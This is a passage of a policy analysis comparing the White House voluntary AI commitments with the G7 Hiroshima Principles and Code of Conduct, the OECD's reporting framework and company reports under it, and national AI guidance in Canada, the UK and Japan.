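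There is little evidence from 2026. On its voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic labels its practices with the pledges they relate to, including the Hiroshima Code and promises made in Seoul. No label refers to the 2023 White House commitments. The missing label proves little, because the page had no such label in November 2024 either, even though its closing list then included the White House commitments. Anthropic still describes much of what it promised in 2023, including outside red-teaming, bug bounties and published test results.

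No signatory appears to have announced that it was withdrawing. Wang and colleagues note that the government rescinded Biden's executive order but did not undo the commitments. It is harder to tell whether the commitments have expired under their own terms. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It covers severe risks and the protection of model weights, which overlap with the first and third commitments, but Anthropic does not list watermarks or bug bounties among its subjects. The White House text does not specify whose regulations would cause the commitments to expire, or whether one commitment can lapse while the others continue.

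## The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, set beside the White House commitments

American and European officials were already planning an international code of conduct when the White House promised in July 2023 to work with allies on one. They had announced the plan at the end of May at the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and commissioners from both sides. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, argued that voluntary codes could fill the gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws governments eventually write for it, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*.

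*The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024) repeats reports that the EU wanted the code to follow its AI Act and that the United States resisted. Much of the published text comes from the White House commitments, some of it word for word. The US State Department wrote in its cyberspace strategy, in a passage reposted as *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7. Inflection AI, one of the July signatories, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, on the day the code came out, that the code built on the White House commitments and made them apply "not just in the US but globally".

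### Eleven points and eight commitments

The Principles and the Code have the same eleven headings, apart from a few words in the fifth. In the Principles, a short explanation follows each heading, and the Code keeps most of that text. The table pairs each point with the closest White House commitment, whose number is in brackets.

| Hiroshima point | Closest White House commitment | Main additions by the G7 |
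|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing and reducing risks | Red-teaming (1) | Action on the risks found; nuclear, chain-reaction and democratic risks |
| 2. Monitoring after release | Rewards for reporting flaws (4), in part | Watching for incidents and misuse |
| 3. Public reporting | Public reporting (6) | Risks to human rights; updates to reports |
| 4. Information sharing | Information sharing (2) | Incidents and evaluation reports |
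| 5. Governance and risk policies | None | The whole point |
| 6. Security | Security of model weights (3) | Algorithms, datasets, servers and physical security |
| 7. Provenance | Watermarks and provenance (5) | Text as well as sound and images; labels |
| 8. Research on risks | Research on societal risks (7) | Disinformation, intellectual property, environmental effects |
| 9. The world's greatest challenges | Society's greatest challenges (8) | The UN's development goals |
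| 10. International technical standards | Fragments of 2 and 5 | A separate point on standards |
| 11. Data, privacy and intellectual property | None, though 7 mentions privacy | Data quality and copyright |

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Under the first Principle, organisations should test their systems with both their own staff and independent outsiders, and take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risks they find. They should also try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The Code adds that testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. It also lists seven risks that testers should consider.

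This list shows the borrowing most clearly. The White House commitments mention the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'", and the Code mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". On hacking, both texts note that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 changed one verb in that passage, from "aid" to "enable". In the passage on weapons, it added a reference to non-state actors and left out a comma from the American list, so "design, acquisition" became "design acquisition".

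The G7 also lengthened the list of risks. The White House text covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and the Code adds nuclear ones. The G7 added interference with critical infrastructure to the White House's concern about models that control physical systems. Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation, have their own entry. The societal risks include bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law, although neither Hiroshima text mentions gender, as Cupać (2025) observes in *The Gender Code*.

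The last entry is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction that harms "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The G7 gives no example, but an AI system that wrongly shuts down part of a power grid and overloads the rest would presumably qualify. A developer would probably find it hard to test for this risk before release, since the damage depends on what other people have connected to the model.

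As the list of risks grew, the duty to act on it became weaker. In July the companies promised to give "significant attention" to each risk. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), written for the companies that joined in September, added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In the Code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable, because the developer of an image generator need not spend months testing whether it helps people make pathogens. But the developer of a general chatbot can use the same wording to justify minimal testing.

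The G7 asks for more than the White House did in two respects. First, it asks for mitigation in both of its texts. The American red-teaming commitment obliges companies to look for dangers, support research and publish their testing procedures, but not to fix what they find. The closest American equivalent is a general promise, elsewhere in the commitments, to "proactively manage the risks of AI". Second, the Code applies throughout development, so it covers a powerful model that a company uses only in-house, whereas the American commitment concerns "major public releases".

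The second Hiroshima point also adds that organisations should monitor systems in use for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The White House text acknowledges that weaknesses may survive red-teaming, but its only remedy is to reward outsiders who report them. The G7 kept a much weaker version of that remedy. The companies had committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" or to include AI in existing ones. In the Code, organisations are only "encouraged to consider" these measures, which are given as examples. The Principles do not mention bounties. A developer could reasonably claim to follow the Code if it monitored its own systems and gave outsiders only an email address for reporting problems.

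### Public reports and shared information

The third Hiroshima point and the sixth White House commitment have nearly identical headings. Both concern public reports on a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Under the Principles, organisations should publish a report with "meaningful information" for every significant new release, and the report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output.

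The Code suggests what to include in the report, and most of the items come from the White House commitments: safety evaluations, important limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and red-teaming results. The G7 added evaluations of risks to human rights and asked organisations to keep the reports up to date, so a report may need revision after an incident. But the Code introduces the list with "for example", so a developer can leave out any single item, even the red-teaming results.

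The White House commitments have a different loophole, because companies should publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is "responsible". This limit is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker. The Code's point on public reports has no such limit, but its looser wording also leaves companies room to withhold these evaluations.

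The White House text on information sharing covers risks, dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". The G7 text covers these too, and adds evaluation reports and incidents. Companies that signed the White House commitments committed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, while under the Code organisations "should establish or join mechanisms" for the same purpose.

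None of the texts defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the office that should receive the report. But they give companies several reasons to withhold information. The September version of the White House commitments makes sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and contracts, and the G7 wants companies to protect intellectual property when they share information. Mostyn, Kristensen and colleagues (2024), in *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*, also warn that competitors who exchange information about unreleased products need to take care that it does not look like collusion under antitrust law.

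### Governance policies and security

The fifth Hiroshima point has no real equivalent among the White House commitments. Under it, organisations should write, apply and publish policies on how they govern AI and manage its risks, along with privacy policies that cover personal data, prompts and outputs. Mostyn and colleagues summarise this as if organisations should disclose the prompts and outputs themselves. The governments are very unlikely to have meant this, as it would defeat the purpose of a privacy policy.

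In the Code, the G7 adds that organisations should update their risk policies regularly and train staff in their duties. Signatories to the White House commitments had promised only to publish their "red-teaming and safety procedures". A testing procedure covers how a company examines a model, but a governance policy should also cover who decides what to do with the results. The G7 leaves the substance of that policy to the developer. A policy that lets the chief executive release any model after reading a risk assessment would satisfy most of the Code's wording.

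The Code's sixth point, on security, also copies a long passage from the White House commitments. The two texts share twenty consecutive words, beginning with "establishing a robust insider threat detection program". Both require protection to match what a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

The G7 widened this commitment. The White House version covered "proprietary and unreleased model weights", while the Hiroshima texts also mention algorithms, datasets, servers and physical security. Under the Code, organisations should assess their cybersecurity risks, manage vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly.

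The Code is also firmer than the Principles on model weights. The Principles list securing the weights among the things that good security "may include", whereas under the Code organisations "should" require staff to store and work with weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access. This does not ban developers from publishing their weights, because the stated aims are to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", and a developer that decides to publish has sanctioned the release.

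### Provenance, standards and data

The White House commitment on watermarks covers only sound and images, while the seventh Hiroshima point covers AI-generated content in general, including text. The Hiroshima point also encourages organisations to label systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. But watermarking text reliably is difficult, and the G7 asks for it only "where technically feasible". The White House signatories "will" develop tools to check whether their systems made a particular item, while under the Hiroshima texts organisations "should also endeavor" to do so.

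The G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), a draft from October, called for provenance data that identified the model "but without including user information". In the final text the data "need not include user information", which is almost exactly the American wording. This small change weakened privacy by letting developers choose whether to include information that could trace content to the person who requested it.

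The tenth point asks organisations to help develop international technical standards and, "where appropriate", to use them. Parts of it also have American origins. The White House signatories had pledged to work with standards bodies on a framework "to help users distinguish" human from AI-generated sound and images, and the same four words appear in the Code. The G7 extended the idea to standards for testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. The wording is modest, but Schildkraut and Millar think common standards might lead to technical agreement where governments have not managed to agree politically.

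The eleventh point, on data, is the weakest. The G7 "encourages" organisations to manage the quality of their data to reduce harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. The only "should" in this part of the Code is about complying with the law, which organisations must already do. Mostyn and colleagues find it unclear how firms are supposed to follow this point in practice.

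The Code is weaker on training data transparency than the Principles it is meant to expand. Under the Principles, organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". The Code lists transparency only as one of the measures that organisations "could include", alongside training techniques that protect privacy and tests of whether a model reveals confidential data. A publisher that wants to know whether a developer trained on its books would therefore do better to cite the Principles.

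The G7 also dropped an idea that would have been useful for safety. The October draft called for safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". Under that wording, a developer might have had to consider, before training a model, whether to remove detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses from the data. The final version covers data that could cause bias, but does not mention data that could make a model dangerous.

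### Research and public benefit

The research commitments changed least. In America the companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks, particularly bias, discrimination and privacy. The eighth Hiroshima point covers "societal, safety and security risks", and the Code adds disinformation, intellectual property, the protection of vulnerable groups and AI's effects on the environment. The White House wanted companies to manage risks so that AI's "benefits can be fully realized", and the G7 text closes with almost the same words, "so that their benefits can be realized".

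The ninth point asks organisations to prioritise AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges". The White House had mentioned climate change, cancer and cyber threats. The G7 kept climate change, replaced cancer and cyber threats with global health and education, and tied the effort to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Both texts also ask developers to help people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology.

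"Prioritize" is a stronger verb than "support", which the White House used for this kind of research. Taken literally, it means the G7 wants a company to put a model for climate science ahead of a more profitable shopping assistant. Probably no government expects this, and neither text includes a way to measure how much a developer has done.

### From "commit" to "encouraged"

In the White House document, "companies commit" or "companies making this commitment" appears under every heading. In the Principles, organisations never commit to anything. In the Code, the verb appears in only two of the eleven points, those on testing and research, and the section on security refers once to "a commitment" to manage vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, organisations "should" act or the G7 encourages them to. The section on testing also contains the phrase "organizations making these commitments", apparently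 left over from the American text, although the Code alone does not commit anyone to anything.

The code also has no list of signatories and no procedure for joining, and refers only to organisations that "may endorse" it. Still, the G7 leaders asked developers to commit to it, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called on them to "sign and implement" it as soon as possible. The Reporting Framework later let companies describe their practices publicly.

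Companies could still declare their support, and some did so at once. Inflection AI listed all eleven actions and wrote that it supported every one. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) quotes Anthropic's November 2023 statement that the code "will inform our development and deployment practices". Anthropic's promise is much more cautious, because a company can let a code inform its practices and still decide against most of it.

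Signing a voluntary commitment can have legal consequences. Schildkraut and Millar point out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish unfair or deceptive business practices. It has already penalised companies for breaking their own voluntary privacy policies. The two argue that the White House commitments potentially became enforceable in the same way because the companies made them in public. A developer that has never publicly accepted the Hiroshima Code has made no promise about it that could support such a case. Inflection's statement that the code "commits us" to the highest standards would give the FTC a stronger basis for one.

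Commentators disagree about how precise the Code is. Christodorescu and colleagues, who summarised a workshop held at Google, think it stands out among AI principles for being relatively specific about who should do what. In *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, consider the eleven points too vague for developers to subscribe to or put into practice without more detail. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also think the Code's vagueness makes it less useful.

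The two judgements rest on different comparisons. The list is very concrete compared with the OECD principles, since it includes self-replicating models and nuclear weapons. But it falls short as instructions for an engineering team, because it sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum level of risk. CSIS is less convincing on whether companies can subscribe, since Inflection did so within hours and a vague text is usually easier to accept than a precise one.

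### Which systems, and for how long

Five of the eight White House commitments excluded every model on the market in July 2023, while the Code covers "the most advanced AI systems", whether or not they are already in use. When the G7 published the Code, GPT-4 was outside those five commitments, but any plausible reading of the Code would cover it, including the request that developers monitor systems after release.

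However, the lack of a benchmark makes the Code's scope less clear. A company whose new model is slightly weaker than its competitors' can conclude from the July wording that the model is out of scope, but under the Code it has to guess. A company that wants to avoid applying the Code could therefore leave out a model that a cautious company would include.

Both texts are meant to fill a gap until governments act, but they differ in when they would end. The White House signatories intend their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is an expiry condition, although a vague one. The G7 calls on organisations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". On a strict reading, this call would end once the governments had finished, but seven countries and the EU are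 unlikely to finish at the same time or to declare that they have finished. A company subject to a new law could argue that its American commitments have lapsed. It would be harder to argue this about the Code, which the European Commission presented from the start as a complement to binding rules.

### The bar on unacceptable uses

The introduction to both Hiroshima texts contains a prohibition that the White House commitments lack, and it is the closest any of these documents comes to forbidding the release of a model. Organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, seriously harm individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable".

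The final prohibition is narrower than the one in the October draft. In the draft, the G7 asked organisations not to develop or deploy systems that enable criminal misuse or pose substantial risks, so a developer had to consider what a model could do in anyone's hands. The final wording concerns how organisations develop or deploy a system, so a developer that has restricted access or added safeguards can argue that a dangerous model is acceptable. This change is reasonable for a technology with many uses, but it makes the prohibition much easier to comply with.

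The two final texts also differ by one verb. Under the Principles, developers should not act in a way that would "enable" criminal misuse, while under the Code they should not act in ways that "promote" it. The Code's verb is less demanding but more workable, because very few developers promote crime, while almost any capable chatbot enables some of it, for example by writing a convincing fraudulent email.

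The governments may not have intended every such difference. In the sentence on states and human rights, the Code still uses "ensure", while the Principles, published the same day, use the weaker "promote". This mismatch suggests hurried editing as much as a negotiated concession.

### The twelfth principle

The G7's December version of the principles, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, lists the eleven headings without the explanations beneath them. For the detail, it refers readers to the October text, to be read with "due consideration to their capacity and their role".

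Some of the points apply to deployers more than others. A bank with an AI chatbot can monitor for misuse, publish a risk policy and tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but it cannot secure model weights it does not hold or trace the data another company used to train the model. The G7 does not specify which points only developers can apply.

Under the twelfth principle, AI actors should help make the use of advanced AI trustworthy and responsible. They should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others. The G7 wants this to include learning how advanced AI can create new risks or worsen existing ones, such as the spread of disinformation. It also encourages the relevant actors to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

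The White House also wanted the public to understand AI better, but it gave companies the duty of helping citizens learn. The twelfth principle gives users a share of the responsibility, though only as a mild request. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the Code builds on only the other eleven principles, which is logical for a document about developers.

### Room for each jurisdiction

Both October texts contain almost the same sentence, which in the Code reads "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". A government can therefore choose law, voluntary measures or no further action.

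Schildkraut and Millar take this sentence to show that, beyond the high-level principles, there is no consensus on how to regulate even the most advanced AI. They conclude that an international company will have to satisfy the strictest law that applies to it or keep its products out of that market. They think the Code gives businesses little hope that complying in one country will soon count as complying in another.

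Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more optimistic. They compared policies across the G7 and found considerable overlap with the Code. Japan has made the most direct use of the freedom the sentence allows. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes national guidelines for AI businesses that include the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors. There is also some evidence of influence in Europe. Members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the Code had directly inspired some sections of the AI Act, though the Japanese government, which led the Hiroshima process, helped fund the CSIS paper.

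Both findings can be true, because two governments may agree that developers should test for cyber risks while one fines those that don't and the other makes testing voluntary. A company can then reuse its tests in both places but still needs separate legal advice. The Code helps with the tests, and its sentence on jurisdictions allows legal requirements to differ.

### A dangerous hacking ability before release

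Suppose a company plans to launch a new model in a month. Its testers discover that the model can find an unknown flaw in widely used server software and write a program that exploits it. The model is more powerful than any model on the market, so all the texts cover it.

Under the White House commitments, the company was right to look for this ability, and it should work towards telling governments and other developers about it. It must protect the unreleased weights, which are now more valuable to a thief. If it releases the model, it must publish a report that includes as much of the evaluation as it can responsibly disclose. It has not promised to remove the ability, restrict who can use it or delay the launch. It could deliberately leave the ability in place, since under the text defensive applications may make it "appropriate to include".

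The Principles add that the company should take appropriate measures so that the system does not "pose unreasonable risks". It might train the model to refuse such requests, offer the ability only to security firms it has vetted, or postpone the release. After launch, it should watch for misuse and respond. The company still decides which measures are appropriate and how much risk is unreasonable.

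Under the Code, the testers should also work in a secure environment, document their results and test again at later checkpoints, for instance after the company has added safeguards. The company should consider mitigation together with "relevant actors across sectors". The maker of the server software is an obvious candidate, although none of the texts explicitly requires the company to warn it. The Code repeats the White House commitments' remark about defensive uses, so a restricted release to security researchers would fit it well. An unrestricted release with no safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the rule against deployment that poses substantial risks, but no one is responsible for stopping it.

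The company might also cancel the launch and keep the model for its own engineers. It would then not have to publish a report under the White House commitments or the Code, because both require one only when a model is released. It would still have to protect the weights under both. The Code would also apply to testing during internal use, and the company should share what it had found with the authorities "as appropriate".

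## How the Hiroshima code is monitored

In December 2023 the G7 ministers promised to work out with the OECD how to monitor compliance with the Hiroshima Code. CAIDP records that when they met in Trento, Italy, on 15 March 2024, they asked for "tools and mechanisms" to track how organisations that commit to the code apply it. The OECD responded with the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices. The OECD publishes their answers online.

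### From the pilot to the first reports

The OECD tested a draft of the reporting scheme with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The organisations included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing. None came from France, or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year. After the pilot, the OECD planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and propose a brand for organisations that took part.

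The framework opened on 7 February 2025, and in April the OECD published reports from 19 organisations. The organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven large or specialised Japanese technology companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

The entry conditions are loose enough that a school could take part. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation must develop or deploy advanced AI and be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. ("HAIP" stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.) The word "advanced" excludes almost nobody, because the OECD defines advanced AI systems here in much the same terms as any AI system. The geographical condition matters more because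 China meets none of the three criteria, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek, cannot submit a report.

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections that regroup the Code's eleven actions. The OECD asked how organisations identify risks, secure their systems, report to the public, govern themselves and label AI-generated content, and what they do for safety research and the public good. Most questions were open-ended, and there was no page limit. The reports that Bogen and colleagues examined ran from 9 to 60 pages.

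Companies wrote these reports for different readers. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* lists international bodies, regulators, business customers, the general public and the companies' own employees as audiences. Some companies wanted to show governments that they were ready for future regulation, while others used the report to reassure clients. Few outsiders seem to know the reports well. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents, all people working on AI, had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

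Under the rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD then lists them under the HAIP brand if they have also committed to the Code. This list is the nearest thing the Code has to a register of signatories, but the OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

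The OECD can delist an organisation that gave false information, acted against its own report or went more than a year without filing. OECD staff do not check the answers, so they would normally depend on a journalist, regulator or whistleblower to discover a false one.

### The OECD's analysis of twenty reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. These were the 19 from April and one that the Canadian company TELUS Digital filed in May. The analysis describes its findings as preliminary, but in the press release the OECD (2025) went further and announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence for this was what those developers had written about themselves.

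The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, says that organisations developing highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds, meaning stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that a model with a "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with a "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it any further. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. These answers go well beyond the Code, but both companies had already published these policies.

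On provenance, the OECD found that most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures. This looks much worse than the high watermarking scores in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, probably because the OECD's sample of twenty organisations included telecoms operators and consultancies.

Organisations commonly worked with universities and governments, but less often with civil society. Organisations that sell to other businesses often disclosed information about their systems mainly in contracts, which the public cannot read.

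The OECD also acknowledged that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found several reasons for this in the 24 reports they examined. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their tests worked.

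Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is valid as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But the objection comes from the organisations that would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, and that companies with strong practices gain little from reporting if readers cannot tell them from weaker ones.

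### Three answers about model weights

The 2025 questionnaire had a five-part question on security. One part covered how the organisation protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". Others covered how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. The table compares the answers that three frontier developers published in April 2025.

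| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access to unreleased weights | Refers to its website | Does not specify | Only people whose roles require it |
| Insider threats | Refers to its website | Dedicated team | Dedicated team |
| Outside audits | Refers to its website | Audits "can involve" outside experts | At least once a year |
| Number of people with access | Not in the report | Not in the report | Not in the report |
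| Findings of audits | Not in the report | Not in the report | Not in the report |

OpenAI's answer is the most useful of the three. Besides the measures in the table, the company wrote that it keeps weights in secured infrastructure with cryptographic protection and real-time monitoring, and that a committee of its board oversees the programme. Readers still cannot tell how many employees have access, who the auditor is, or whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

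Google described its security organisation at length, including round-the-clock monitoring and teams that attack its own systems. It said it stores its frontier models within its own infrastructure, supported by people with "world-class expertise". But it did not address limits on access, the example given in the question. Google may well have strict limits, since elsewhere in its report it mentions security measures to prevent the theft of model weights.

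Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five parts with one sentence, which directs readers to two sections of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire this way, which makes it look the least open of the three. But the two-person rule for sensitive access, which Wang and colleagues found in its public documents, is more specific than anything in the other two answers.

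Links save companies from repeating text they have already published, but they make the report a less reliable record because the linked pages can change. Anthropic has since updated its voluntary commitments page, so a reader who follows a link to it from the 2025 report may not find what the company said publicly in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies copy the relevant text into their answers, even if they have already published it elsewhere.

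### The questionnaire after May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and wanted it to attract more small and medium-sized companies. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number at 57. The ministry also wrote a guide for newcomers, based on common features and good practices in the earlier reports.

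Respondents now begin by choosing one or more roles: model developer, application developer (an organisation that builds products on top of models) or deployer. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* uses symbols to show which questions it recommends for each role. For example, only model developers are expected to explain where their training data comes from, but many questions are for all three roles.

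The other main change is that many questions now have boxes to tick, usually followed by space for an explanation. On the protection of valuable assets, an organisation can tick that it limits access by role, stores weights in a secure environment, logs access or makes staff sign confidentiality agreements. Readers can compare these answers quickly, but they learn less about the quality of the security measures, since a company with a basic password system and one with guarded, isolated servers might tick the same box. The OECD therefore also asks for a description of the main measures, though a company can still answer that question as vaguely as before.

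Some of the new questions are better than the old ones. The OECD asks organisations how they decide when a severe risk is "unreasonable", a word the earlier texts leave undefined. Organisations without formal thresholds can describe how they assess severe risks instead. They should also explain who has the authority to deploy a model, and on what evidence. A new question is about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. Organisations that have no controls on their agents can answer "Not currently implemented".

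To report its copyright safeguards for lawful data use, a developer can tick that it prepares data in a "transformative" way, or that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data. Both terms come from American arguments over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Although these boxes are listed as safeguards, a developer that ticks them is stating a legal position on its training, which does not protect an author who disagrees.

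### Who has reported under version 2.0

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September 2026. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. On 30 November 2026, its register included new reports from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google has probably filed one too, since one American entry in a copy of the register from that date has no name, and neither does the entry for Google's 2025 report.

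Pledges did not reliably predict who would report. About 20 of the 55 organisations named on the launch list had reported by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were on the list but had not reported, though Amazon had completed the old questionnaire in October 2025. Mistral has never filed. Anthropic reported without having been on the list. Some of the remaining organisations may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and the September date was only a cut-off for its analysis.

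Meta and xAI do not appear in the register under either version. This is a larger gap than Mistral's late report because both companies build frontier models and neither has used the G7's channel to publish even an unverified account of how it applies the Code.

The OECD does not appear to have published its next analysis by early December 2026. On its overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD describes the 2025 paper as an analysis of 25 reports, but it covers only 20. The other five, including Amazon's and Hitachi's, arrived after the paper was published.

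### Whether reports make developers accountable

Reports under the framework can hold companies accountable only if outsiders can check them and a bad answer has consequences for the company. The framework is weak on both counts, although G7 ministers credited it with "reinforcing accountability" at their meeting in Montréal in December 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. They recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit and what it found.

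The OECD's main penalty is delisting, and it shows little sign of applying its rules strictly. OpenAI and Microsoft filed reports in April 2025 and not again until the third quarter of 2026, so both exceeded the twelve-month limit. Both companies' reports remain in the register, although the OECD was replacing the questionnaire during part of that time, which is a fair excuse for the delay.

A false report could have legal consequences outside the OECD. Schildkraut and Millar see American consumer protection law as a possible check on the White House commitments, and it might also apply to a report whose author has attested to its accuracy. But this legal risk gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI's answer on access would be false if it let staff view weights they did not need, whereas a claim to employ world-class experts is almost impossible to disprove. Bogen and colleagues observed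 a related pattern, in which the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have.

The evidence of effects inside companies is better. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. Business customers, such as a bank choosing a chatbot, can also use the reports to question a supplier and put the answers into a contract, so they are probably better able than the OECD to hold a developer to its report.

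Developers have also become more open for reasons unrelated to the G7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which are their policies on severe risks, as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta and xAI did this without filing a Hiroshima report, which suggests that the approaching laws mattered more than the Hiroshima code. But the institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

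CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards public accountability, but in June 2025 it still urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The evidence seems to support both positions. Regulators, customers and researchers can use the reports to hold a developer to account, but publishing them does not force a developer to do anything differently.

### The Friends Group and its partners

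The Friends Group of countries that support the process aims to spread the Hiroshima texts beyond the G7. It met in person in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026. At the end of the second meeting, on 16 March, it announced an Action Plan for 2026. It leaves the collection of company reports to the OECD.

At the first Tokyo meeting, the group added a Partners' Community of companies, international bodies and civil society organisations. It began with 16 members and had 38 by March 2026, including the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, CAIDP and most of the large American developers. The members' job is to help the Friends Group's governments put the Hiroshima texts into practice and to encourage AI developers to file reports.

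Bogen and colleagues suggest a more practical role for the governments, which could take good reports into account when they buy AI systems, choose partners or award funding. A developer that filed a poor report, or none, might then lose a sale, so companies would have a commercial reason to answer well. But governments would first need a way to tell whether a report is good or only well written.

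The partners could also submit reports themselves. Adobe and IBM both belong to the community that is supposed to persuade others to report, but by the end of November 2026 neither had a report in the register.

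## National guidance in Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan

Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan published national guidance for AI developers within seven months of one another. Canada published its guidance on 27 September 2023 and the United Kingdom on 27 October, three days before the Hiroshima Code. Japan followed in April 2024. Politicians in all three countries also planned binding rules on AI. Canada's bill did not pass, no British bill has appeared, and Japan passed a much milder law than its ruling party had first proposed.

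| | Hiroshima Code | Canada's voluntary code | UK's *Emerging Processes* | Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Developers of the most advanced AI | Developers and managers of general-purpose generative AI | Developers of frontier AI | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI, with extra principles for advanced AI |
| Testing | Internal and independent tests at several checkpoints | Red-teaming and benchmarks, plus outside audits before a public release | Evaluations and red-teaming, linked to capability thresholds | For advanced AI, as in the Hiroshima texts |
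| What to publish | Reports on significant releases; risk policies | Capabilities, limits and types of training data | Safety policies and model reports, with some details for governments only | For advanced AI, as in the Hiroshima texts |
| If a developer ignores it | No penalty | No penalty, but the government lists who signed | No penalty, but companies' own policies are public | No penalty, but the state can investigate and advise under a 2025 law |

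### Canada's code and its six outcomes

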